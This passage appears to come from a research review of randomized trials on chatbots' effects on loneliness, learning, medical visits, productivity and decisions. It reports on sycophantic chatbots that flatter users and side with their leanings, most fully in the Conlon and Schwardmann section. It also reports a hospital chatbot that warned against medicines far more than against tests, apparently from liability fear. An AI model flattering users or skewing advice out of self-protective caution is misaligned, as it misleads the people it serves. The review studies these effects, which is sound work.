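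The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported some differences between the assigned groups. The revised version, from October, found no significant effects of topic or medium. People who chose to use the chatbot more still fared worse, whichever group they were in, but this is only a correlation. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial also cannot show whether a month of use made people more or less lonely than they would otherwise have been.

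The correlation with heavy use is observational, because the researchers set only a minimum time and participants decided how far to exceed it. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot longer because they have fewer people to talk to, and a bad month could increase both loneliness and use. A later trial gives some reason to doubt that time spent causes the harm. Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI for two weeks and found that the break reduced loneliness as much in lighter daily users as in heavier ones. It reduced loneliness more in people who had had their accounts longer. However, participants reported their own daily use, which was mostly for practical tasks.

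Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the 981 participants and asked whom they would rather talk to about personal issues. Over the month, preferences shifted from people toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. What participants wanted thus changed in a trial where the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness. People in the open-ended group chose how personal their conversations became, so a link between personal conversation and changing preferences in that group is not a randomized effect.

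The same paper has better causal evidence from two experiments lasting a few minutes. People chose whether to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had asked for a human. When these people got the AI, they were somewhat more satisfied, but they did not rate it significantly higher than a human partner for empathy or enjoyment.

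That looks like wanting without much extra liking, but people may simply have learned something about their options. Those who had asked for a human expected little emotional support from the AI and got more than they expected, while those who talked to a human got less. This would become a problem if people extended the comparison between the AI and a stranger to friends and relatives, whom the experiments did not include.

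### Effects on loneliness

The most encouraging results come from measurements made soon after a conversation. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a friendly, empathetic chatbot worked better than one that was merely helpful, and a useless one had no effect. The benefit recurred when people had a 15-minute conversation every day for a week. These findings show that warmth can affect how people feel in the short term, but not whether people end up less lonely after the conversations stop or the novelty wears off.

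Longer trials have mostly failed to find a lasting benefit. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that assigned first-year university students to text every day with a supportive chatbot called Sam, text with a random fellow student, or write a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a fellow student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Lead author Ruo-Ning Li told UBC that the team had expected the AI to help about as much as the other student (*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot did improve students' mood right after they used it.

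*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika, a companion app, with word games and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. With 183 people in two groups, however, the trial would usually detect only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships, but the researchers did not randomize how people saw it, and those who wanted company most also tended to see Replika as more humanlike.

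In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a random half of 12,365 French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice, while the rest went on as usual. Those who had the conversations became lonelier, more depressed in mood and less satisfied with life, and they ate dinner alone more often. A trial this large can detect differences as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so an effect can be statistically significant without changing people's lives much.

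| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | Journal, or texting a fellow student | No better than the journal; lower only with a fellow student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other topics or media in ChatGPT | No significant difference |
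| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher with the AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | One day without AI | Lower after two weeks without AI |

The French trial may also be a case of divergence. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, people assigned to talk to an AI rated their conversations as enjoyable and, on average, more pleasant than the control group did. But the researchers had not assigned the control group any conversations. If its ratings came from people who had talked to an AI anyway, or were about conversations with other people, the comparison of satisfaction is not cleanly randomized, though this problem does not affect the finding of harm to welfare.

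It is less clear that the AI caused the harm. Participants had to discuss something personal every day for four weeks, whether or not they had anything on their minds. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, but a diary might do the same. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed their feelings did slightly worse than people who discussed policy with the same chatbots, which suggests that dwelling on personal matters may itself be harmful. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes a trial of career advice that kept the subject the same. People who worked through nearly the same questions with a GPT-4o chatbot ended with a slightly weaker sense of purpose than people who answered them in a written survey. So conversation with an AI may do a small amount of additional harm, at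 least when the chatbot presses people to make decisions, as this one did.

In the deactivation trial, removing AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, which is consistent with the French trial, where adding personal AI conversations made people lonelier. During the break, people also felt more supported by others, but their mood and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly. Exploratory analysis suggested that people may have become less lonely partly because they spent more time with others and were more satisfied with that time.

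If that explanation is right, chatbots should do less harm to people who have little company to lose. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Everyone in the program seems to have had the chatbot, so part of the decline could have come from staff attention or from people joining when they felt loneliest. The larger randomized trials mostly recruited from the general population or from existing AI users, so their averages may not apply to isolated older adults.

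## Trials in classrooms, clinics and workplaces

In schools, hospitals and software projects, researchers can compare users' opinions of the chatbot with exam papers, prescriptions and finished work, whereas they can measure loneliness only by asking people. Few trials allow a full comparison, because most gave the control group no chatbot to rate.

### Math practice with and without safeguards

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two AI tutors on nearly a thousand high school students. In each session, students used their notes and textbook to solve practice problems on material their class had already covered, then took an exam without notes or AI. During practice, one randomly assigned group could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model (GPT-4) but had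 instructions, written with teachers' input, that were meant to protect learning. A third group had no AI.

Students who practiced with GPT Base got practice grades 48% higher than students who had no AI, and those who used GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students got grades 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI, while the safeguards in GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both tutors were very successful. The exam came right after the practice, so it didn't measure what students remembered weeks later.

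The researchers also asked students how they thought they had done. According to PsyPost, the GPT Base group believed they had learned as much as their classmates, and the GPT Tutor group believed they had performed significantly better. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high-achieving students who used AI were too optimistic.

These are beliefs about one's own learning, which are not quite opinions of the chatbot. If they count as satisfaction, GPT Tutor comes close to partial divergence, since its users felt they had done better without a matching gain on the exam. GPT Base does not show divergence, because its users, who had learned less without noticing, felt no better than the others about what they had learned.

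Ordinary AI tools can improve learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay in a supervised room, with or without AI. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information. They scored higher on a test they took without AI immediately afterwards, and still somewhat higher a week later. They also enjoyed learning more, so satisfaction and benefit coincided in this trial. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. If students chose for themselves how to use it, however, this difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

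### A course tutor that few students used

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a fall 2025 trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. The tutor answered questions using materials chosen by each course's instructor. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would offer the tutor.

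In sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Across all courses the gap was 0.29 standard deviations, significant only at the 10% level. Students with access also took part less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes, by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparison. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for others.

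These are large effects for a tool that few students used. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, reports that only about 15% of students with access opened the tutor, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the tutor harmed only the students who used it, and 15% of the same-course group used it, each user's grade would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class.

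Something else must therefore explain much of the difference. Instructors may have taught differently because they expected the tutor to answer questions. Chance is also plausible, because each side had only 15 instructors and a few strict graders could shift the average. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the study, sees no clear findings in it. The university has held off on offering the tutor to everyone.

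Liu and colleagues surveyed both students and instructors. Students who used the tutor were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking their instructors fewer questions, but this reflects their habits rather than their opinion of the tutor. The trial does not show that students liked a tool that lowered their grades. Few came back to it, which suggests that most were not very interested.

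### Lessons led by teachers

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with a better result. The trial included 1,763 students in 48 junior secondary math classes. Researchers randomly chose half of the classes in each school and grade to use Gemini in its tutoring mode. In two lessons a week for eight weeks, teachers in these classes introduced a topic, had pairs of students work on it with Gemini, led a class discussion and summed up. The other classes had their usual lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same training, so the training alone cannot explain the gain.

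| | Maryland | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided when to use the tutor | Students | Teachers |
| Amount of use | About 15% of students used it at least once | 69% of students used it for 12 hours or more |
| How the tutor replied | Direct answers by default; only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on | 76.4% of messages asked guiding questions; 2.1% gave solutions |
| What students wanted | 73.8% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions | 5.0% of conversations focused on getting direct answers |
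| Measure of learning | Final course grades | Tests by an outside firm that did not know which classes had the tutor |
| Effect, in standard deviations | −0.37 in sections of the same course | +0.26 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49) |
| Opinions collected | Surveys of students and instructors | Focus groups with teachers |

Any of these differences could matter, and so could the setting. A tutor may add more in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, while students in Maryland could already use other AI tools. The gain in Sierra Leone was also the effect of the whole lesson plan, including working in pairs and discussing the results, which might have helped even without Gemini.

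Teachers in the focus groups said students rushed to class and asked for more time with Gemini. This suggests students liked a tutor that also helped them, but the evidence is secondhand and comes from teachers who knew they were in a trial. Students who were already good at math benefited more.

Gains differed considerably in other trials that involved instructors or a coaching tutor. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. In *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, students in remedial math sessions used Khan Academy with an AI tutor set to coach them instead of giving answers. They gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Both results concern learning, so they don't show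 how learning relates to students' opinions of the tools.

### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Patients rated a medical chatbot very highly in a trial that Chen, Li and colleagues ran at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June 2025 (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). A random half of the patients who booked online with one of 117 doctors received a link to the chatbot, which discussed their symptoms and gave medical information before the visit. The main analysis covers 11,666 visits. Patients of another 62 doctors never received a link and served as a second comparison group.

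In a survey after their visit, 84% of the chatbot users who responded called the chatbot very helpful and another 11% called it somewhat helpful. But patients who had been offered the chatbot rated the visit itself lower than patients who had not. About 83% were very satisfied with the visit, compared with about 86% in the other groups, and the share who found communication with the doctor very smooth was 2 percentage points lower. 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% in the other groups. The differences in communication and intended compliance were statistically significant, but the difference in satisfaction was not.

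The 84% comes from people who selected themselves twice, first by using the chatbot and then by answering the survey. Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link, and those who expected little from it presumably did not use it. Only 13% of all patients answered the survey. If users answered at the same rate as the rest of their group, the figure is based on roughly 110 people. Nobody rated a different chatbot, so there is no comparison for the figure.

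Survey response rates also complicate the comparison between groups, because patients with access answered less often (about 11%, against 13.5% of the control group). If they had answered at the control group's rate, about 150 more of them would have responded. If all 150 had intended to comply fully, the share of respondents with access who intended to do so would rise to about 87%, and the remaining gap could easily be due to chance. If all 150 had been very satisfied, the gap in satisfaction would disappear. These are extreme cases, but they don't account for the possibility that offering a chatbot also changed which kinds of people answered.

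The size of the drop in compliance is another reason for caution. If 17% of respondents with access had used the chatbot, and use alone caused the drop, the share of users who complied fully would have had to fall from 90% to about 58%. More likely, users were overrepresented in the survey, or something other than the chatbot caused part of the difference.

Medical records, which cover all completed visits, are much better evidence. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Prescriptions of antibiotics and Traditional Chinese Medicine both fell. Total spending did not change significantly.

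These changes match the chatbot's advice. It attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of Traditional Chinese Medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a company risks more by recommending the wrong drug than by recommending an unnecessary test. The researchers also gave the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, which showed the same pattern but varied a lot in how cautious they were about medication.

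It is unclear from these records whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may have been an improvement, but some patients may have missed a drug they needed. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. This difference was only marginally significant, and it might mean that they recovered or that they saw no point in going back. Lower compliance is equally ambiguous, and despite their stated intentions, patients in all groups bought their medicines and completed their tests at about the same rate.

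Doctors saw the visits differently from patients. Doctors whose patients had access to the chatbot were more likely to say that communication was very smooth and that patients described their symptoms very clearly, but they also reported less compliance. Only 171 doctors answered, so these differences are uncertain. If the differences are real, patients with access came better prepared but expected more from an appointment that lasts nine minutes on average.

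This trial is not a case of divergence, because the high rating was for the chatbot itself, with nothing to compare it to, and the effects on prescriptions and tests are hard to call good or bad. It does show that a helpfulness rating can reveal little, since patients could not have known from their own visit that the chatbot was shifting treatment from medicines toward tests.

### Judging medical scenarios

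*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people, chosen to represent the UK's adult population, read scenarios such as a young man's severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the hospital. Doctors wrote the scenarios, so the researchers could say which decisions were right. One group used a language model, and the control group used whatever they would normally rely on, such as an online search.

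People with a language model did not make better decisions than the control group. The announcement's subtitle overstates this finding by describing chatbots as "less helpful than search engines". The models did well on standard medical tests, but people often did not know which details to give them. The replies also mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. Newer models may have more medical knowledge, but that would not necessarily help someone who leaves out the key symptom.

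The announcement gives no ratings of the chatbots, so it is unclear from it whether people were satisfied with help that did not improve their decisions. The participants were also not ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains, and has more reason to keep asking questions.

### Software developers who felt faster

The best-known workplace example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% before the trial, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

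The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR reported that developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with newer tools, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect, but METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance is a sign of satisfaction, and it kept some of the tasks where AI may have helped most out of the trial.

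Developers may keep misjudging how the tools affect their speed even if the tools stop slowing them down. Those in the first trial were experts on their own projects, yet after finishing the work they still thought the tools had made them faster. However, METR had asked them about time saved, and someone can reasonably prefer a tool that is slower but less tiring.

### Whether people mistake ease for benefit

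One explanation could cover both the students and the developers. A chatbot takes over the parts of a task where people get stuck, so the work feels easier, and they take this as a sign that they are learning more or working faster. Ease is a fair guide when people work alone, because tasks usually become easier as they get better at them, but with a chatbot the work may feel easier because the chatbot is doing part of it.

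The math trial only partly supports this. Students with GPT Base did better in practice and did not notice that they had learned less. But if ease alone had shaped their judgment, they should have thought they had learned more than their classmates, and they did not. The students with GPT Tutor, whose practice grades had more than doubled, did feel they had done better. They may have been judging by how many problems they got right rather than by how easy the work felt.

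None of these trials varied ease alone. Researchers could do so by comparing two tutors that give the same explanations but leave different amounts of work to the student. Before an exam without AI, and again after students see their results, researchers could ask them how much they have learned. If students mistake ease for learning, the less demanding tutor should get higher ratings before the exam but not afterward.

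The closest thing to a test of whether students equate ease with benefit comes from a Chilean university, where Gallegos studied a course-specific AI assistant. Some students received guidance on using it to learn for their final exam. They then used it more like a tutor, which normally requires more thinking. The guidance raised exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations and made students 12 percentage points more likely to pass. It also raised the assistant's perceived usefulness by 0.38 standard deviations, whereas students who simply equated ease with benefit should have found it less useful.

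## Trials in which the gap narrowed or disappeared

Satisfaction and welfare can also rise together, as they did for the Chilean students who got guidance. A few other trials also suggest this, including one that tested whether an ordinary chatbot's mild flattery makes people's decisions worse.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

If a chatbot backs whatever a person is inclined to do, people who start on opposite sides of a question should end up further apart. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this prediction on 1,510 American adults. Each participant did 10 of 30 tasks, usually with a few dollars at stake. The tasks included splitting money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill, sharing $3 with a stranger and putting a price on two bags of coffee.

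Participants first said which way they were leaning, for instance toward sending the stranger a substantial amount or little to nothing. For each task, the researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, talk to a default chatbot, or talk to a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots had the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic one was also told to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Conversations lasted about three minutes and began with a message stating the person's leaning.

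The default chatbot already favored the user's side. Another language model identified the arguments in each conversation. On average, 62% of the default chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic version's.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the chatbots moved people's choices further apart by comparing the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions. In an invented example, people who lean toward generosity send the stranger $1.90 on average without a chatbot, and people who lean toward keeping the money send $1.10. The gap is $0.80, or 1 standard deviation if the standard deviation of all the amounts sent is also $0.80. After talking to a chatbot, the first group sends $1.80 and the second $1.16, so the gap shrinks to $0.64, or 0.8 standard deviations, and choices have *converged* by 0.2 standard deviations. If the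 chatbot had instead moved the averages to $2.00 and $1.00, the gap would have grown by 0.25 standard deviations.

In the actual data, the groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and the default chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap. The table shows each chatbot's effect on people's decisions compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
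|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposite-leaning groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap in how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about decisions with no correct answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The default chatbot was estimated to bring the two groups closer together in 25 of the 30 tasks. Three tasks had only two options, such as voting or not voting, and may have inflated the average convergence. Someone who already leans toward voting can only change her mind in one direction, so anything that makes people less consistent will bring the two groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with ratings of certainty, convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14 but remained clearly significant.

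Convergence alone doesn't show that people are better off. Two people who differ in how much they dislike risk have good reason to invest differently, and a chatbot that drew both toward the middle could leave each worse off. Accuracy is easier to interpret, but only seven of the tasks had a correct answer. The default chatbot improved accuracy on those tasks. The more sycophantic one seemed to improve it almost as much, but its benefit shrank to 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks.

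The more sycophantic chatbot moved people further apart in how certain they were about which side was right, but not in what they chose. Conlon and Schwardmann mention this only briefly, although it resembles the increase in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found when people discussed politics with sycophantic chatbots. A few minutes of encouragement may affect how sure people feel before it affects what they do.

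### What users thought of extra flattery

Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, although this difference was only marginally significant. Their answer could determine which chatbot they got, so it is better evidence of preference than a stated intention. All three differences are tiny. Participants preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o much more strongly, rating it 0.18 points more useful.

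This comparison shows no divergence between satisfaction and welfare, because extra flattery raised neither ratings nor accuracy. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not pushing companies toward more sycophancy, but add that people may still like the amount the default chatbot already provides. Their experiment had no chatbot less sycophantic than the default, so it cannot show whether users would like a franker one less, as Naveed and Fain's participants did.

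Participants also said whether they would rather talk to the AI about the current task or save the conversation for a later one. They preferred to use it on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and were less interested in using it on moral tasks. If people choose the same way in daily life, they consult chatbots most when there is something to learn. But many people bring moral and personal questions to chatbots, and choices among 30 small economic tasks are weak evidence of how someone will use a chatbot after a quarrel.

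### Expert predictions and 102 other models

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and most expected the opposite result. Nearly 85% correctly predicted that the default chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that, if it was, it would push people's choices apart. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them think of its effects first. Even so, the result is a reason not to infer a chatbot's effect on users from the tone of its replies.

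One possible reason for the surprise is that the chatbots in the experiment were unusually frank. To check, the researchers sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026, and measured the share of supporting arguments in the first reply. Every model favored the user's side on average, but 73.5% did so less than the experiment's default chatbot, and all did so less than its more sycophantic version. This tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024.

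The measure can miss uncritical approval. In about 27% of cases the rater found no argument for either side, and the researchers scored these as perfectly balanced, so a reply of only "great choice" would count as neutral. This is less of a concern because separate ratings of agreement and flattery also showed no substantial rise. But the messages were all about economic decisions, while the audit by Cheng and colleagues used personal conflicts and harmful conduct. A model could give balanced advice about savings accounts and still take the user's side in a family conflict.

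### Users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a model of users who know that chatbots flatter and correct for it. The chatbot has its own estimate of the best answer, *s*, and shifts it toward the user's leaning by an amount β. The user expects a shift of *b*, subtracts that from what she reads, and takes a weighted average of the result and her original opinion. The weight on the chatbot's advice, *w*, depends on how informative she thinks it is. If two users start Δ apart and lean in opposite directions, the gap between them changes by

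*w* × [2(β − *b*) − Δ].

Suppose one user thinks a used bicycle is worth $120 and another thinks it is worth $80, a gap of $40. The chatbot estimates $100, and both users give its estimate the same weight as their own (*w* = 0.5).

| Chatbot's shift | Users expect | It tells them | They end up at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | $115 and $85 | $110 and $90 | $20 |
| $15 | No shift | $115 and $85 | $117.50 and $82.50 | $35 |
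| $30 | No shift | $130 and $70 | $125 and $75 | $50 |

When both users expect the flattery, they work out the chatbot's real estimate and move toward it. When they expect none, they still converge a little if the chatbot's flattering answers are closer together than their own opinions were. They move apart only if the chatbot tells each of them something more extreme than they already believed. In the model, flattery can therefore do harm in two ways: users may underestimate how sycophantic chatbots usually are, or a particular chatbot may be more sycophantic than usual. The more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment would be an example of the second, and it did produce less convergence.

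The model also assumes that the chatbot has useful information. In Batista and Griffiths's theory, the chatbot invents its evidence, so users have no real estimate to recover, and they do not know to discount what it tells them.

The evidence that users discount flattery is weak. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that choices converged by 0.29 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly but by only 0.07 among the rest, who presumably know less about how chatbots behave. But in their model, underestimating the flattery should reduce convergence by the same amount with both chatbots, and the two groups hardly differed with the more sycophantic one. Frequent users, who rated the conversations as considerably more useful, may give a chatbot's advice more weight, which would fit both findings.

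Some experts had predicted convergence, reasoning that obvious flattery would backfire and make people doubt themselves. If so, more flattery should have produced more convergence, but in the experiment it produced less. The chatbots' arguments also mattered more than their compliments, since the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than ratings of flattery did. This fits the role of one-sided facts in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

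### One conversation about a breakup

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had little reason to care about most of their decisions. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) studied breakups, which people care about a great deal, in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* They randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and Britain either to talk to a chatbot called *overit* for about 20 minutes or only to fill in surveys in the same app.

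The chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had instructions to find and question a belief that was keeping the person unhappy, such as "I'm not good enough". The researchers worried that a model told to be both supportive and challenging would drift into only being supportive, so they divided the conversation into four phases, each with its own instructions. They also used a second call to the model to check whether the chatbot had identified and challenged a belief.

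A week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points among people who had used the chatbot and by 3.7 points in the control group, from about 35 in both groups. This difference was large (d = 0.70), but after about a month it was much smaller (d = 0.26) because the control group had kept improving. The chatbot may still have helped people by speeding up a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Chatbot users were also more satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their likelihood of recommending the app at 7.9, compared with 5.8 in the control group, and they found the app more trustworthy and supportive. But the control group's app had given them only questionnaires. A chatbot that merely agreed with people might have earned even higher ratings while helping less, and this trial could not have detected that. Some users found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, although others valued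 it.

About a third of participants (32.7%) did not complete the survey after a week, with similar losses in both groups. If the people who dropped out of the chatbot group had improved only as much as the control group, the advantage would fall to about 3.6 points, so dropout alone is unlikely to explain the result. The effects of attention and expectation are harder to rule out. Only chatbot users saw their distress converted into a "breakup recovery score", which may have influenced their later answers. Menzel and colleagues propose comparing *overit* with a supportive chatbot that does not challenge anyone's beliefs, which would show whether people prefer the version that helps them more.

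### Six weeks with a well-being app

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as keeping a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use it at least two days a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. By the end, app users reported more positive feelings than students on the waiting list (d = 0.33). App users' loneliness also fell faster, and they did slightly better on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a general measure of flourishing. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

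These benefits are less certain than their number suggests. For the outcomes that improved, tests of whether the groups changed differently over time gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Because the trial had eight main outcomes, none of these results would remain significant after either of the corrections for multiple testing that Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues used. About 66% of students completed all four surveys, and dropout was similar in the two groups. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

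The Flourish trial measured satisfaction only loosely, although people often have results like it in mind when they say that users like chatbots that are good for them. Of the app users asked at the end to write about what the app was like, 58% mentioned better well-being. The control group had no app to comment on. Cachia and colleagues also treat average use of 3.5 days a week as a sign of the app's appeal, but students had been told to use it, and only 43% met the two-day minimum throughout.

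The app may have reduced loneliness because it encouraged students to contact other people. That might explain why it seemed to do better than the supportive chatbot in the trial by Li and colleagues. But the comparison group in that trial kept a journal, which is harder to beat than a waiting list.

### Learning about politics

Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme, but chatbots can also leave people better informed. In randomized trials with 2,858 people, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had participants look into political issues using either a chatbot or an ordinary web search. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that both methods strengthened belief in true statements and weakened belief in false ones by about the same amount.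 The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says this was true of all four issues tested, even when the chatbots were told to be more persuasive.

People can become both more knowledgeable and more extreme in their views, for instance when they learn only true facts that favor their own side. Luettgau and colleagues measured the effect on knowledge and Rathje and colleagues measured the effect on extremity, so their results are compatible.

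Other experiments have generally also found that chatbots can inform people. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey had Americans research crime rates or vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave California voters either a chatbot with access to official information about ballot measures or a digital voter guide. Those with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident, whereas a sycophantic chatbot might be expected to increase overconfidence.

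By contrast, *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports an experiment in which people who got their news through GPT-4o felt they had learned more than people who used Google News, but were worse at telling true information from false. This is close to a divergence between satisfaction and welfare, although feeling that you have learned more is not quite an opinion of the chatbot. GPT-4o also retrieved less relevant and more controversial material, so poor sources may have done more harm than flattery.

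### Reconciling the results

The trials differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain why some found harm and others did not. The table lists the main differences.

| Trial | Comparison arm | Strength of sycophancy | Outcome | Stakes | Duration | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Disapproving chatbot | High, but close to ordinary products | Willingness to repair | Mild real conflicts | One session | Worse |
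| Rathje and colleagues | Disagreeable chatbot, or chat about pets | High | Extremity and certainty | Political opinions | One session | More extreme; accuracy not measured |
| Bo and colleagues | Less sycophantic chatbot | High | Errors fixed | Laboratory task | 10 to 15 minutes | Worse |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | High | Satisfaction with social life | Own life | Three weeks | Slightly worse |
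| Kirk and colleagues | Colder chatbot | Probably rose with warmth | Emotional health | Own life or policy | Four weeks | No difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Typical | Accuracy | A few dollars | Three minutes | Better |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default chatbot | Above any other model tested | Accuracy | A few dollars | Three minutes | No clear difference |
| Menzel and colleagues | Surveys only | Low by design | Distress | Own breakup | One session, one-month follow-up | Better |
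| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Not varied | Mood and loneliness | Own life | Six weeks | Slightly better |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Web search | Not varied | Political knowledge | Real political issues | One session | Same gain |

The strength of sycophancy has the best experimental support, because Conlon and Schwardmann varied it at random while keeping the tasks the same. More sycophancy weakened convergence and moved people's certainty apart. Its strength may also explain why users seem to love flattery in some trials but not in others. Naveed and Fain's participants liked the default chatbot better than an objective one but did not significantly prefer a more flattering one to the default. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one. Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot already flattered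 users, and making it more flattering slightly lowered its ratings. These results fit a pattern in which satisfaction rises as a chatbot becomes more agreeable, then levels off or falls at about the agreeableness of chatbots already on sale. If the pattern is right, satisfaction and welfare conflict mainly when a company considers making its chatbot less agreeable.

The comparison arm also matters. The three improvements in the table are relative to having no chatbot, and the harms are relative to a chatbot that flattered less. An ordinary chatbot may therefore help people more than no advice but less than a franker chatbot would. The comparison arm cannot explain every result, however, since Fréget and colleagues found that daily personal conversations with AI left people lonelier than carrying on as usual.

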